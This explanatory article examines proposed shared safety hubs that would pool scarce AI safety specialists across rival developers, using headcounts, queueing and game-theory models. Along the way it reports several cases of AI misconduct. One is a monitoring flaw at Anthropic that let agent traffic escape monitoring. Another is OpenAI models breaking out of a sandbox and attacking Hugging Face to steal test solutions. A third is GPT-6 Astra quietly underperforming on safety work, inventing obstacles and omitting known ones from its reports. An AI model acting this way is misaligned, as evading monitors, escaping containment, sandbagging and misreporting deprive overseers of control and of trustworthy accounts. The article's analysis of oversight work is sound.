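# Shared safety hubs: pooling scarce AI safety expertise among rival developers

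## What a shared safety hub is

A shared safety hub is an institution that would bring AI safety specialists together to work for several competing companies. It is one proposed remedy for a shortage of these specialists. The few companies that train the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, need to know before releasing a new model whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could deceive the people who run it. Few people have the skills to find out. Each company employs some of them and also turns to outside groups, but these groups are small and several companies call on them at once.

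Other industries have comparable arrangements. Hospitals send rare cases to specialist centres, chipmakers have jointly funded research, and nuclear operators review one another's plants. No known institution serves all the leading AI developers in this way, so evidence about how a hub would work comes from smaller arrangements within AI and from these other industries, where the technology and incentives differ.

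Outside testers were under strain by the summer of 2026. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the connection caps the number of requests, so a large evaluation may not finish in time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that tests advanced models, had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it could not hire enough researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* identified the obstacle as a shortage of talent rather than money, and METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

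A shortage of people is only part of the difficulty. Developers also choose how long a testing window lasts and how many requests a tester may make. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these limits exist because companies grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, much of the difficulty would remain unless a hub changed the terms of access as well as adding specialists.

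### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Safety expertise is the skill to test advanced models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and to research ways of making them safe. A hub is an institution that concentrates safety expertise and serves several competing developers. A developer's own safety department is not a hub because it serves only one company, nor is a trade association that employs nobody who can test a model.

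A member is a developer that uses the hub and accepts its terms. Designation is a formal decision by members or a government that a named institution is the hub for a defined task and period.

METR already does much of what a hub would do, but without being designated as one. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and it also works with British and European government bodies. But each engagement depends on a developer's consent. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. With designation, members would agree in advance what they owe the hub, for what task and for how long. How much this changes in practice depends on the terms. If members could drop the hub after one unwelcome finding, its position would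 be close to METR's today.

### Three jobs

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), a survey of the legal obstacles, lists several forms of safety collaboration: joint testing, incident reporting, exchange of safety methods, shared computing power, agreed pauses in development, and common standards. Companies could agree on pauses and standards without sharing specialists. The work that calls for pooled specialists is research on making models safe, testing of particular models, and emergency help after an incident.

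Researchers look for methods that apply to many models, such as ways to train a model not to deceive its users, or to tell what it is doing from its internal computations. Much of this work can use models that are already public, and it need not follow anyone's release schedule. When it does need a developer's newest model, it requires deep access, because researchers may want to observe the model's internal activity, train it further, or handle its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that attackers who compromised such access could steal the weights, remove safety controls or plant a hidden backdoor. The rules for a research hub mostly concern who picks the questions, who owns the results and who may publish them. Because such a hub does not judge its members, it needs less protection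 from their displeasure than a testing hub does.

Testing ends in a verdict on one model or one company's safeguards, which is useful only if it arrives before the decision that depends on it. The nearest example is a pilot that began in February 2026, in which four rival developers opened their systems to the same outside group. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working text that a model produces on the way to an answer). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

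A tester with access only to the model may miss flaws in the systems around it. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). As Charnock and colleagues recount, METR found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone who could only send the model questions from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

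The testing job also needs rules that the research job mostly doesn't. The tester must be free to reach an unfavourable conclusion, and the tester and developer must agree beforehand on what the tester may publish and what the developer may redact. The timing of tests is also disputed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important threshold, because a model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. On that view, testing shortly before release is too late, and a testing hub would need access throughout a model's development. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend continuous assessment, with periodic reviews only as a stopgap.

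Emergency help comes after harm has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's summary of Hugging Face's analysis, the models took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, all aimed at stealing the solutions to the test. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

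METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A proper investigation may need the agents' full transcripts, saved versions of the model from different stages of training, the environment in which it ran, and enough computing power to run it again. Hardly any of this can wait while lawyers draft a contract, so an emergency hub should sign its contracts and vet its staff before an incident.

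Its legal position differs too. After an incident there may be a victim and a police inquiry, and a court can order the investigators to hand over their findings. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Confidentiality terms that suit a routine test may therefore fail in an emergency, and both sides need to know that before they start.

One institution could do all three jobs. One argument for this is that evaluators who already know a developer's systems can begin an investigation sooner, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But a hub that invented a safety method and then tested a model trained with it would be evaluating its own work. A developer in trouble might also hesitate to ask for help from the people who will judge its next model. A proposal for "a hub" is hard to assess until its backers say which jobs it would do.

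### Five forms

Quite different institutions could do this work. The forms below differ mainly in who owns the hub and to whom its staff answer.

| Form | How it works | Nearest case in AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that serves its rivals | One frontier developer puts its own safety staff at competitors' disposal | A single joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 |
| Industry-owned body | Competing developers found, fund and govern it together | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association |
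| Independent nonprofit | An organisation that no developer owns works for several | METR |
| Government institute | A public agency tests models from several companies | The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) |
| International laboratory | Several states fund and staff it together | None; proposals only |

The nonprofit and the government institute are the types of hub that have been tried most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the supply of outside evaluators as a few private groups, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many of the private groups focus on particular risks, so even the best of them covers only part of what a developer needs to know. In an early account of its work, UK AISI reported results for four language models from major companies and said it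 had tested several models before release.

There is much less evidence about developers that serve their rivals. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their joint evaluation in 2025, they tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of the competition authorities may explain this. A single exercise between two companies is also quite different from an ongoing service open to any developer.

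The international laboratory is only a loose suggestion. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that governments outside the United States and China pool money for safety research institutions and share testing facilities. This could lead to an international laboratory, or national institutes could stay separate and lend each other equipment.

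Real proposals do not always fit one row of the table. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body to test the most powerful systems before release. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes the body as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members) under federal oversight. Independent technical experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board, and industry would probably provide most of the money. This puts the proposal between the industry-owned body and the government institute.

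### Co-working spaces and joint development projects

People who work on AI safety already use the word "hub" to mean a city where many safety researchers live, or a shared office there. Constellation, Mox and LISA are such offices. They rent desks to independent researchers and staff of remote organisations, help new groups get started, and hold events. Their tenants choose their own work. A co-working space has no member developers, does not have to provide test results to anyone, and does not give tenants access to unreleased models. A shared safety hub, as defined above, need not have its own building, since its staff might spend most of their time in members' offices. The two can overlap, because a shared safety hub would probably recruit in the cities where these offices are.

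A shared safety hub also differs from a joint project to build advanced AI, in which the partners develop the model together and to that extent stop competing. Members of a hub share only their safety work, and still train their own models and compete to sell them.

The "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter is a promise to help one developer, whereas a hub has to serve several competitors at the same time. OpenAI says that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. (Artificial general intelligence is usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) OpenAI would then be lending its people to another developer, as in the first row of the table, but they would be helping to build the system, and the two developers would no longer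 be rivals. Felstead adds that the clause has no measurable trigger, so it is unclear when it would apply.

### The position in December 2026

Existing arrangements are only partial. Besides METR's pilot with four developers, there is an OpenAI programme, announced in November, in which staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, specialists who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These arrangements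 are agreements between one developer and its chosen assessors, with no common terms across the industry.

Demand for outside specialists is about to rise. In September several companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which was 308 words long according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). On 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials to discuss implementing it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form internal teams and hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The published terms don't call for a shared auditor, so several companies will probably be looking for similar people in the same few weeks, which is the problem a hub is meant to ease.

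The industry's closest plan to a hub is a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on press reports. An organisation could do all of that with a modest staff and leave the testing to others, so whether the new authority would be a hub depends on whether it also employs the specialists.

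## How scarce safety specialists are and what pooling them gains

Nobody has a reliable count of the specialists a hub could employ. For Anthropic alone, one published figure is three times another, mainly because the people counting disagree about what safety work includes.

### Counting the specialists

The most detailed public census is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research, with a combined staff of about 600 full-time equivalents. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's totals for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author estimated each organisation's size by checking its team page, LinkedIn and published research, then making what the author calls an intuitive guess. The estimates of technical safety staff at the large developers are only 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at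 OpenAI.

Several readers thought the count was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the previous edition and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% higher than reported, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. That inference is shaky because the method also changed. The new edition assigns each organisation its current size for every year since it was founded, which inflates the early years regardless of the true number today. There are still good reasons to suspect an undercount. The census leaves out people who split their time between safety and other work, and it omits SecureBio and Irregular, which both test frontier models.

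A testing hub could draw directly on only a fraction of the 600. The census classes just three organisations as evaluators: UK AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together, they employed 100 technical staff in 2025. That is a minimum, because developers employ testers too and researchers in neighbouring specialities could learn the work. But 100 is probably a better guide than 600 to how many specialists a testing hub could draw on at the start.

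A larger count of developers' own staff appeared in March 2026. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures, and when they declined, Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees. Olson published the result in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), a column that also ran as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

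Glass.ai's broad count of 373 includes people who keep systems secure or try to prevent harm to users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). Many of them could not run a test for dangerous capabilities. But the method misses anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none of them supplied a better number. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

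These figures date quickly. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which takes the numbers from the company's securities filing. The census found that the technical safety field had been growing by 21% a year. If Anthropic's safety staff grew even half as fast as the company, both published counts are well out of date.

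Headcounts also don't distinguish junior from senior researchers. By one estimate from spring 2026, training fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 census. But employers struggle to find senior researchers who can choose a problem, run a project and supervise others. Because they lack supervisors, they hire only juniors who need little supervision. The shortage a hub would address is mostly of these senior people. A hub could let one of them guide more juniors than a small team can offer, but teaching would leave them less time to work on members' models.

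### Concentrate or spread

Anthropic's share of the field depends on who is counted. The company has 7% of the technical researchers in the 2025 census and 32% of the people in the Glass.ai count. Estimates on forums where safety researchers discuss their field are higher. One participant guessed that Anthropic employs about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement from which many safety researchers come. The participant had listed organisations in spreadsheets and tried the number out on colleagues, but others doubted it, especially if non-technical people are counted. Another researcher wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic had gone from being the largest single employer of safety talent in 2024 to employing a clear majority of it, but gave no figures.

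Both forum estimates weight people by ability, which probably explains much of the gap. If the estimator thinks one researcher is five times as good as another, that researcher counts five times as much, and nobody else can check the rating. The estimates are only informed opinion. If they are roughly right, a hub that recruited nobody from Anthropic and could not call on its staff would pool less than half of the available skill.

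Researchers have argued for some time about whether this concentration is a mistake. Mark Xu, a safety researcher, argued against it in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a post from around the time of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Google DeepMind may well build the most capable models because it has many talented people and owns a lot of computing power, and Xu wanted a strong safety department wherever those models are built. Anthropic rented its computing power and could lose it if a supplier became a competitor. Xu also suspected that safety researchers are biased towards Anthropic because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work, so more of them go there than would do the most good. Xu had heard that many joined without considering Google DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence.

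Some replies defended concentration as more productive. Strong researchers working in one place learn from each other and criticise each other's work, so the returns may compound. One commenter guessed that Anthropic also gave each safety researcher more computing power. Others doubted that a few extra people could influence a company as large and bureaucratic as Google. One of them thought Anthropic might become the one developer with a good enough safety culture, and considered this worth more than slightly improving a company that could not be fixed. A defender of Google DeepMind answered that published research is useful wherever someone does it.

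Another commenter said that the answer depends on whether safety at a developer is more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese. The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed because an O-ring seal failed. If safety works that way, one weak part can undo all the rest and a thinly staffed department may achieve almost nothing, which favours building one complete team. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most accidents, so an extra researcher helps most where there are fewest layers. Xu's argument depends on something like the Swiss cheese model. Neither side offered evidence for either model, and the right one may differ between jobs. Guarding model weights looks like the O-ring case, since a thief needs only one way in, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities benefits from every additional independent tester.

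The cultural gap between developers has not closed since. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a commentary from October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz still found a greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at its rivals, but thought much of the company did not share it. At OpenAI, David Robinson, the lead writer of its safety reports for major launches, had just resigned in protest, and the company had dismissed three safety researchers. People who leave this way may be available to a hub, but their former employer may not welcome them back as inspectors.

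A hub's specialists would work together, as the defenders of Anthropic's dominance want, but their findings would reach several developers. A hub would do less to address Xu's main concern, which was influence inside the company that builds the strongest model, because visiting specialists can report faults but seldom take part in daily decisions about how to train the next system. Members would still need their own safety departments, which would compete with the hub for recruits.

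### Other shortages and new demand

More specialists would not help much without access to large models, because some of the behaviour that worries researchers does not appear in small ones. Developers ration that access, as testers complained to Axios. Developers also publish some of their own findings late or never, so an outside researcher can spend months rediscovering something a developer already knows.

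Computing power is scarce for a different reason, since safety research competes with other uses for the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Gan assumes a baseline safety share of 5%. In the model, it is better to devote chips to safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that comes after it. In a scenario that starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety early lowers the probability to 51%. Gan describes such numbers as consequences of assumed risks, and they don't directly apply to hubs. But a hub faces the same division of chips, and if members send specialists without computing time, the specialists will have to wait for machines.

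Promises of computing power for safety work can be unreliable. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to a team working on the safety of superhuman AI, but Olson recounts that the company dissolved the team within a year.

Work on unreleased weights also needs secure premises with isolated networks and vetted staff. Much of that cost is the same whether a facility serves one developer or four, so sharing should save money even if it saves no specialist's time. But a facility holding several rivals' models would be a more attractive target than any one developer's.

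Demand for these specialists, meanwhile, is rising. The White House task force's deadline for hiring external auditors is 31 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July could add to demand by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but it has not become law. One frontier developer's policy framework also assumes that a market of private assessors will emerge where none exists now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on that framework, observes that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government-run service might be faster and more independent. Having so few clients also favours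 a shared hub, because a separate assessor for each developer would need its own biologists and security experts and could not keep them all busy.

Developers are competing for the same safety specialists. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), documented working weeks on safety and alignment at the company rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly through moving existing researchers from other work. Growth accelerated after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The reassignments show that a headcount of specialists understates the potential supply, at least at a company with plenty of other AI researchers to retrain, which a nonprofit with 35 employees does not have.

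### What pooling does to a queue

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much time pooling could save. Suppose three developers each have their own safety team. Each developer produces an average of 0.8 testing jobs a month, and each team can finish 1 a month. Jobs arrive at random, independently of each other, and some take much longer than others (technically, arrivals follow a Poisson process and durations an exponential distribution). Each team takes jobs in order of arrival.

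Each team is busy 80% of the time, which sounds manageable. But the idle fifth comes at the wrong moments, and jobs pile up whenever several arrive together or one overruns. For a single team the mean wait before work starts is the share of time the team is busy, divided by the difference between the jobs it can finish and the jobs that arrive:

0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 months

If the three teams instead form one group and take jobs from a common queue, they receive 2.4 jobs a month and can finish 3, so they are still busy 80% of the time. The Erlang C formula, devised for telephone exchanges, gives the probability that all three teams are busy when a new job arrives. It uses the load *a*, the number of jobs that arrive in the time one team takes to finish one job, which here is 2.4.

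1. Work out the term for a full house: *a*³ ÷ 6 = 2.304. Divide it by the idle share, 0.2, to get 11.52.
2. Add up the terms for zero, one and two busy teams: 1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2 = 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 = 6.28.
3. The probability of having to wait is 11.52 ÷ (11.52 + 6.28) = 0.647.
4. Divide by the spare capacity, 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 jobs a month, to get the mean wait: 0.647 ÷ 0.6 = 1.08 months.

Pooling has cut the average wait from 4 months to about 1.1 without adding specialists, because a team that would have stood idle at one developer can take jobs queued at another. For testing before a release, the average matters less than the chance of missing the release date. Pooling reduces the share of jobs that wait more than a month from 65% to 36%.

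A team would probably work more slowly on a rival's system than on the one it knows. METR, for example, needed to know Anthropic's infrastructure to find the flaw in the company's monitoring. The reasoning so far ignores this slowdown, so the table shows what happens to the pooled group if it affects every team.

| Slowdown | Jobs each team finishes per month | Mean wait when pooled |
|---|---|---|
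| None | 1.00 | 1.1 months |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.6 months |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.7 months |
| 13% | 0.87 | 4.1 months |
| 20% | 0.80 | Grows without limit |

A slowdown of about 13% cancels the gain from pooling, and each job also takes longer once it starts. At 20%, the three teams can finish 2.4 jobs a month, exactly the number that arrive, so the backlog keeps growing because they can never make up the time they lose in quiet spells. Nobody has measured the real slowdown for AI safety work. A 13% slowdown means a job takes 15% longer, or three extra days in a month of working days, which does not seem like much time to learn a competitor's systems.

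The margin is narrow partly because the teams are so busy. If each developer sent only 0.5 jobs a month, a job would wait a month on average with separate teams and about five days with a pooled group, and a 13% slowdown would raise the pooled wait to only nine days. A hub with spare capacity can therefore absorb the time it takes to learn unfamiliar systems, but one as busy as today's testers cannot. A hub could also limit the slowdown by giving each specialist a home developer and sending them to a rival only when they would otherwise be idle. Practice should help too, as it does in hospitals that specialise in rare operations.

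Real releases do not arrive independently, either. Competitors respond to each other's launches, and when Mowshowitz wrote about safety culture in October, Google's Argon and Meta's Wonder were both too new to assess properly. In the extreme case, suppose all three developers always submit their jobs at the same moment, with everything else as before. Separate teams would still have a mean wait of 4 months, since each handles only its own developer's jobs. The pooled group's wait would rise from 1.1 months to about 2.6, because one developer's rush would no longer coincide with another's lull. A slowdown of only about 6% would then cancel the gain from pooling.

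The timing of actual releases falls somewhere between independent and simultaneous. The 31 December deadline, though, makes demand nearly simultaneous, since every developer it covers needs an auditor at once. Pooling would help least with that kind of rush. Continuous assessment of the kind Charnock and colleagues recommend would help more, because it moves much of the work to the months between releases.

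As well as shortening queues, a hub could employ a specialist whom no single developer could keep occupied, such as an expert in the synthesis of dangerous viruses. Its staff could also recognise a fault in one company's model that they had already seen in another's. But because the same staff would check every member's models, anything they habitually overlook would go unnoticed at all of them. The calculation includes none of these effects.

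### Whether AI removes the shortage

Faster work would shorten the queue without pooling. In the example, if AI assistance let each separate team finish 1.35 jobs a month instead of 1, the mean wait would fall to about 1.1 months, the same as the hub's best result. A 35% productivity gain would therefore remove the need for a hub to reduce waits, provided the number of jobs did not grow too.

OpenAI's figures make such a gain look plausible for AI research in general. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep these agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

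Agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. They managed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data. Building evaluation environments is a large part of a tester's job. OpenAI's safety researchers also told the company that people had supplied all the main ideas behind their work on its latest models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the overall improvement may come from staff learning which tasks to delegate, so the rates do not measure how much of a specialist's whole job an agent could do.

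AI models can also hinder safety work. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had noticed since August that GPT-6 Astra, then their flagship model, would abandon working solutions on safety projects or report obstacles that did not exist. One researcher tried for days to use Astra in a study of sabotage by models and made progress only after switching to another model.

To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. It scored the results with a hidden marking scheme. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that a gap of 5 percentage points remained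 after the researchers removed open refusals. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every run in which the model's reasoning showed even a passing ethical doubt.

The most likely explanation is excessive caution. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse outright. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives missing from the model's written reasoning. Whatever the motive, an agent that silently does less may lead a tester to conclude that an attack is impossible or a model harmless. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's evaluations found the newer GPT-6.2 models more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

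Specialists therefore have to check agents' work, especially on safety tasks. A hub with access to several developers' models might have an advantage over a single developer that relies on its own model for everything, because it could give the same task to two or three models and investigate where the results differ. The researcher at OpenAI got unstuck in a similar way, by switching models.

Even reliable agents would shift the shortage to other tasks before they ended it. As agents take over the work that is easy to automate, the remaining work takes up more of each researcher's time and limits the pace of research, as OpenAI said in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The remaining work currently includes deciding what to test and judging whether a result is sound, which falls to the senior researchers employers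 already find hardest to hire. That may change quickly. One OpenAI researcher still felt better than the agents at picking promising ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

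## Why rivals share safety work or withhold it

Pooling specialists shortens queues only if rival developers agree to it, and each has reasons to hold back. A developer that lends its best testers to a hub helps its competitors, and one that contributes nothing may still get much of the benefit. Nobody has measured these incentives inside AI companies. The evidence is mostly economic theory, plus some laboratory experiments in which students bought poker chips to avert a hypothetical catastrophe.

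### Safety as a partly public good

A public good is something people can use without paying for it or using it up. Safety work is only partly a public good. Once a developer publishes a test for knowledge of biological weapons, every rival can run it. If the test prevents a disaster, the whole industry escapes the lawsuits and new laws that would have followed. But a developer can also keep a method secret, and can charge more for a model that behaves reliably.

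*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why companies might do too little safety work. Customers, courts and regulators usually push companies to make safe products, but this pressure is weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Competition makes this worse if coming first is valuable. A company that cuts safety work to move faster improves its chance of winning at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to cut too, and they may all end up in much the same positions as before but with riskier products.

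Coming first may not be so valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that later entrants often do better, partly because they can use the leader's research for free. But many people in the industry think that speed matters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system to slow development, and that the petition said no developer could risk slowing down alone. Signing a petition is easy, so the signatures show how employees see the competition rather than what their employers would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

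The invented payoffs in the table show why two developers might both be hasty even though both would prefer to be careful. They are the payoffs for one developer, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is hasty | 5 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, haste gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 1 each, although care would have given them 4 each. If fines or lost customers lower the payoff for exploiting a careful rival from 5 to 3, care becomes the best reply to care, but haste is still the best reply to haste. Each developer's choice then depends on how much it trusts its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, the average payoff is 4*p* for care and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) for haste, so care is better when *p* is above one half.

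Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that favour cooperation. The others are a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when everyone is hasty. A testing hub could plausibly reduce the loss from being careful alone, because shorter queues would leave a careful developer less far behind. If that raised the 0 in the table to 0.5 and the reward for exploitation stayed at 3, a developer would choose care whenever *p* was above one third.

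Free riding is a separate problem, because even a careful developer may prefer that somebody else pay for the research. Suppose a safety study costs 30 and is worth 20 to each of three developers. If they split the cost equally, each pays 10 and gains a net 10. If one drops out and can still read the results, it gains 20, while the other two pay 15 each and gain a net 5. If a second drops out, the third would have to pay 30 for something worth 20 to it, so the study doesn't happen, even though it would have been worth 60 to the three combined.

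An ordinary research club can press companies to pay by withholding its results from those that don't. That threat is weaker for a safety hub, because withholding a safety method from a rival would make an accident at that rival more likely, and the accident could hurt the hub's members too.

### When coordination raises research

Even if developers overcame free riding and decided together how much research each should do, they might agree to do less than they would separately. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when this happens. In their model, two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its production costs, and then how much to sell. The share of this cost reduction that the rival gets for free is the spillover, *b*. It ranges from 0, where the rival gains nothing,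 to 1, where the rival's costs fall as much as those of the firm that did the research.

To keep the algebra short, suppose that each extra unit sold lowers the market price by 1, and that the highest price any customer would pay is 1 more than the initial cost of a unit. Suppose also that the research cost parameter is 2, so that an amount of research *x* costs *x*².

1. Find each firm's sales. When the firms compete, a fall in a firm's own unit cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal fall in the rival's cost reduces them. One unit of the rival's research lowers the firm's cost by *b* and the rival's by 1, so its effect on the firm's sales is proportional to 2*b* − 1. By the same reasoning, the firm's own research has a weight of 2 − *b*. The first firm therefore sells [1 + (2 − *b*)*x*₁ + (2*b* − 1)*x*₂] ÷ 3, and its profit is the square of its sales minus *x*₁².
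2. Let each firm decide separately. It counts only the effect on its own sales, 2 − *b*, and chooses *x* = (2 − *b*) ÷ [9 − (2 − *b*)(1 + *b*)].
3. Let the firms decide jointly. They also count the effect on the other firm, so the weight becomes (2 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1) = 1 + *b*, and they choose *x* = (1 + *b*) ÷ [9 − (1 + *b*)²].
4. Compare the two. Joint decisions produce more research when 1 + *b* is greater than 2 − *b*, which means when *b* is above one half.

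A firm's research lowers its rival's costs through spillover, but it also makes the firm a stronger competitor. When the spillover is above one half, the rival gains more from the lower costs than it loses from the stronger competition. A firm deciding alone ignores this benefit to its rival, so it does less research than would be best for the pair. When the spillover is below one half, research mainly takes sales from the rival, so firms that decide together do less of it to avoid hurting each other.

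| Spillover | Research per firm, separate decisions | Research per firm, joint decisions | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 ÷ 6.84 = 0.175 | 1.8 ÷ 5.76 = 0.313 | Rises from 0.162 to 0.174 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 ÷ 6.84 = 0.263 | 1.2 ÷ 7.56 = 0.159 | Rises from 0.123 to 0.132 |

Because the cost of research grows with the square of the amount done, spending roughly triples in the first case and falls by almost two thirds in the second. Profits rise by about 7% in both cases, so rivals' willingness to coordinate is no evidence that they will do more research. An outsider would have to know the size of the spillover to tell a useful agreement from a harmful one.

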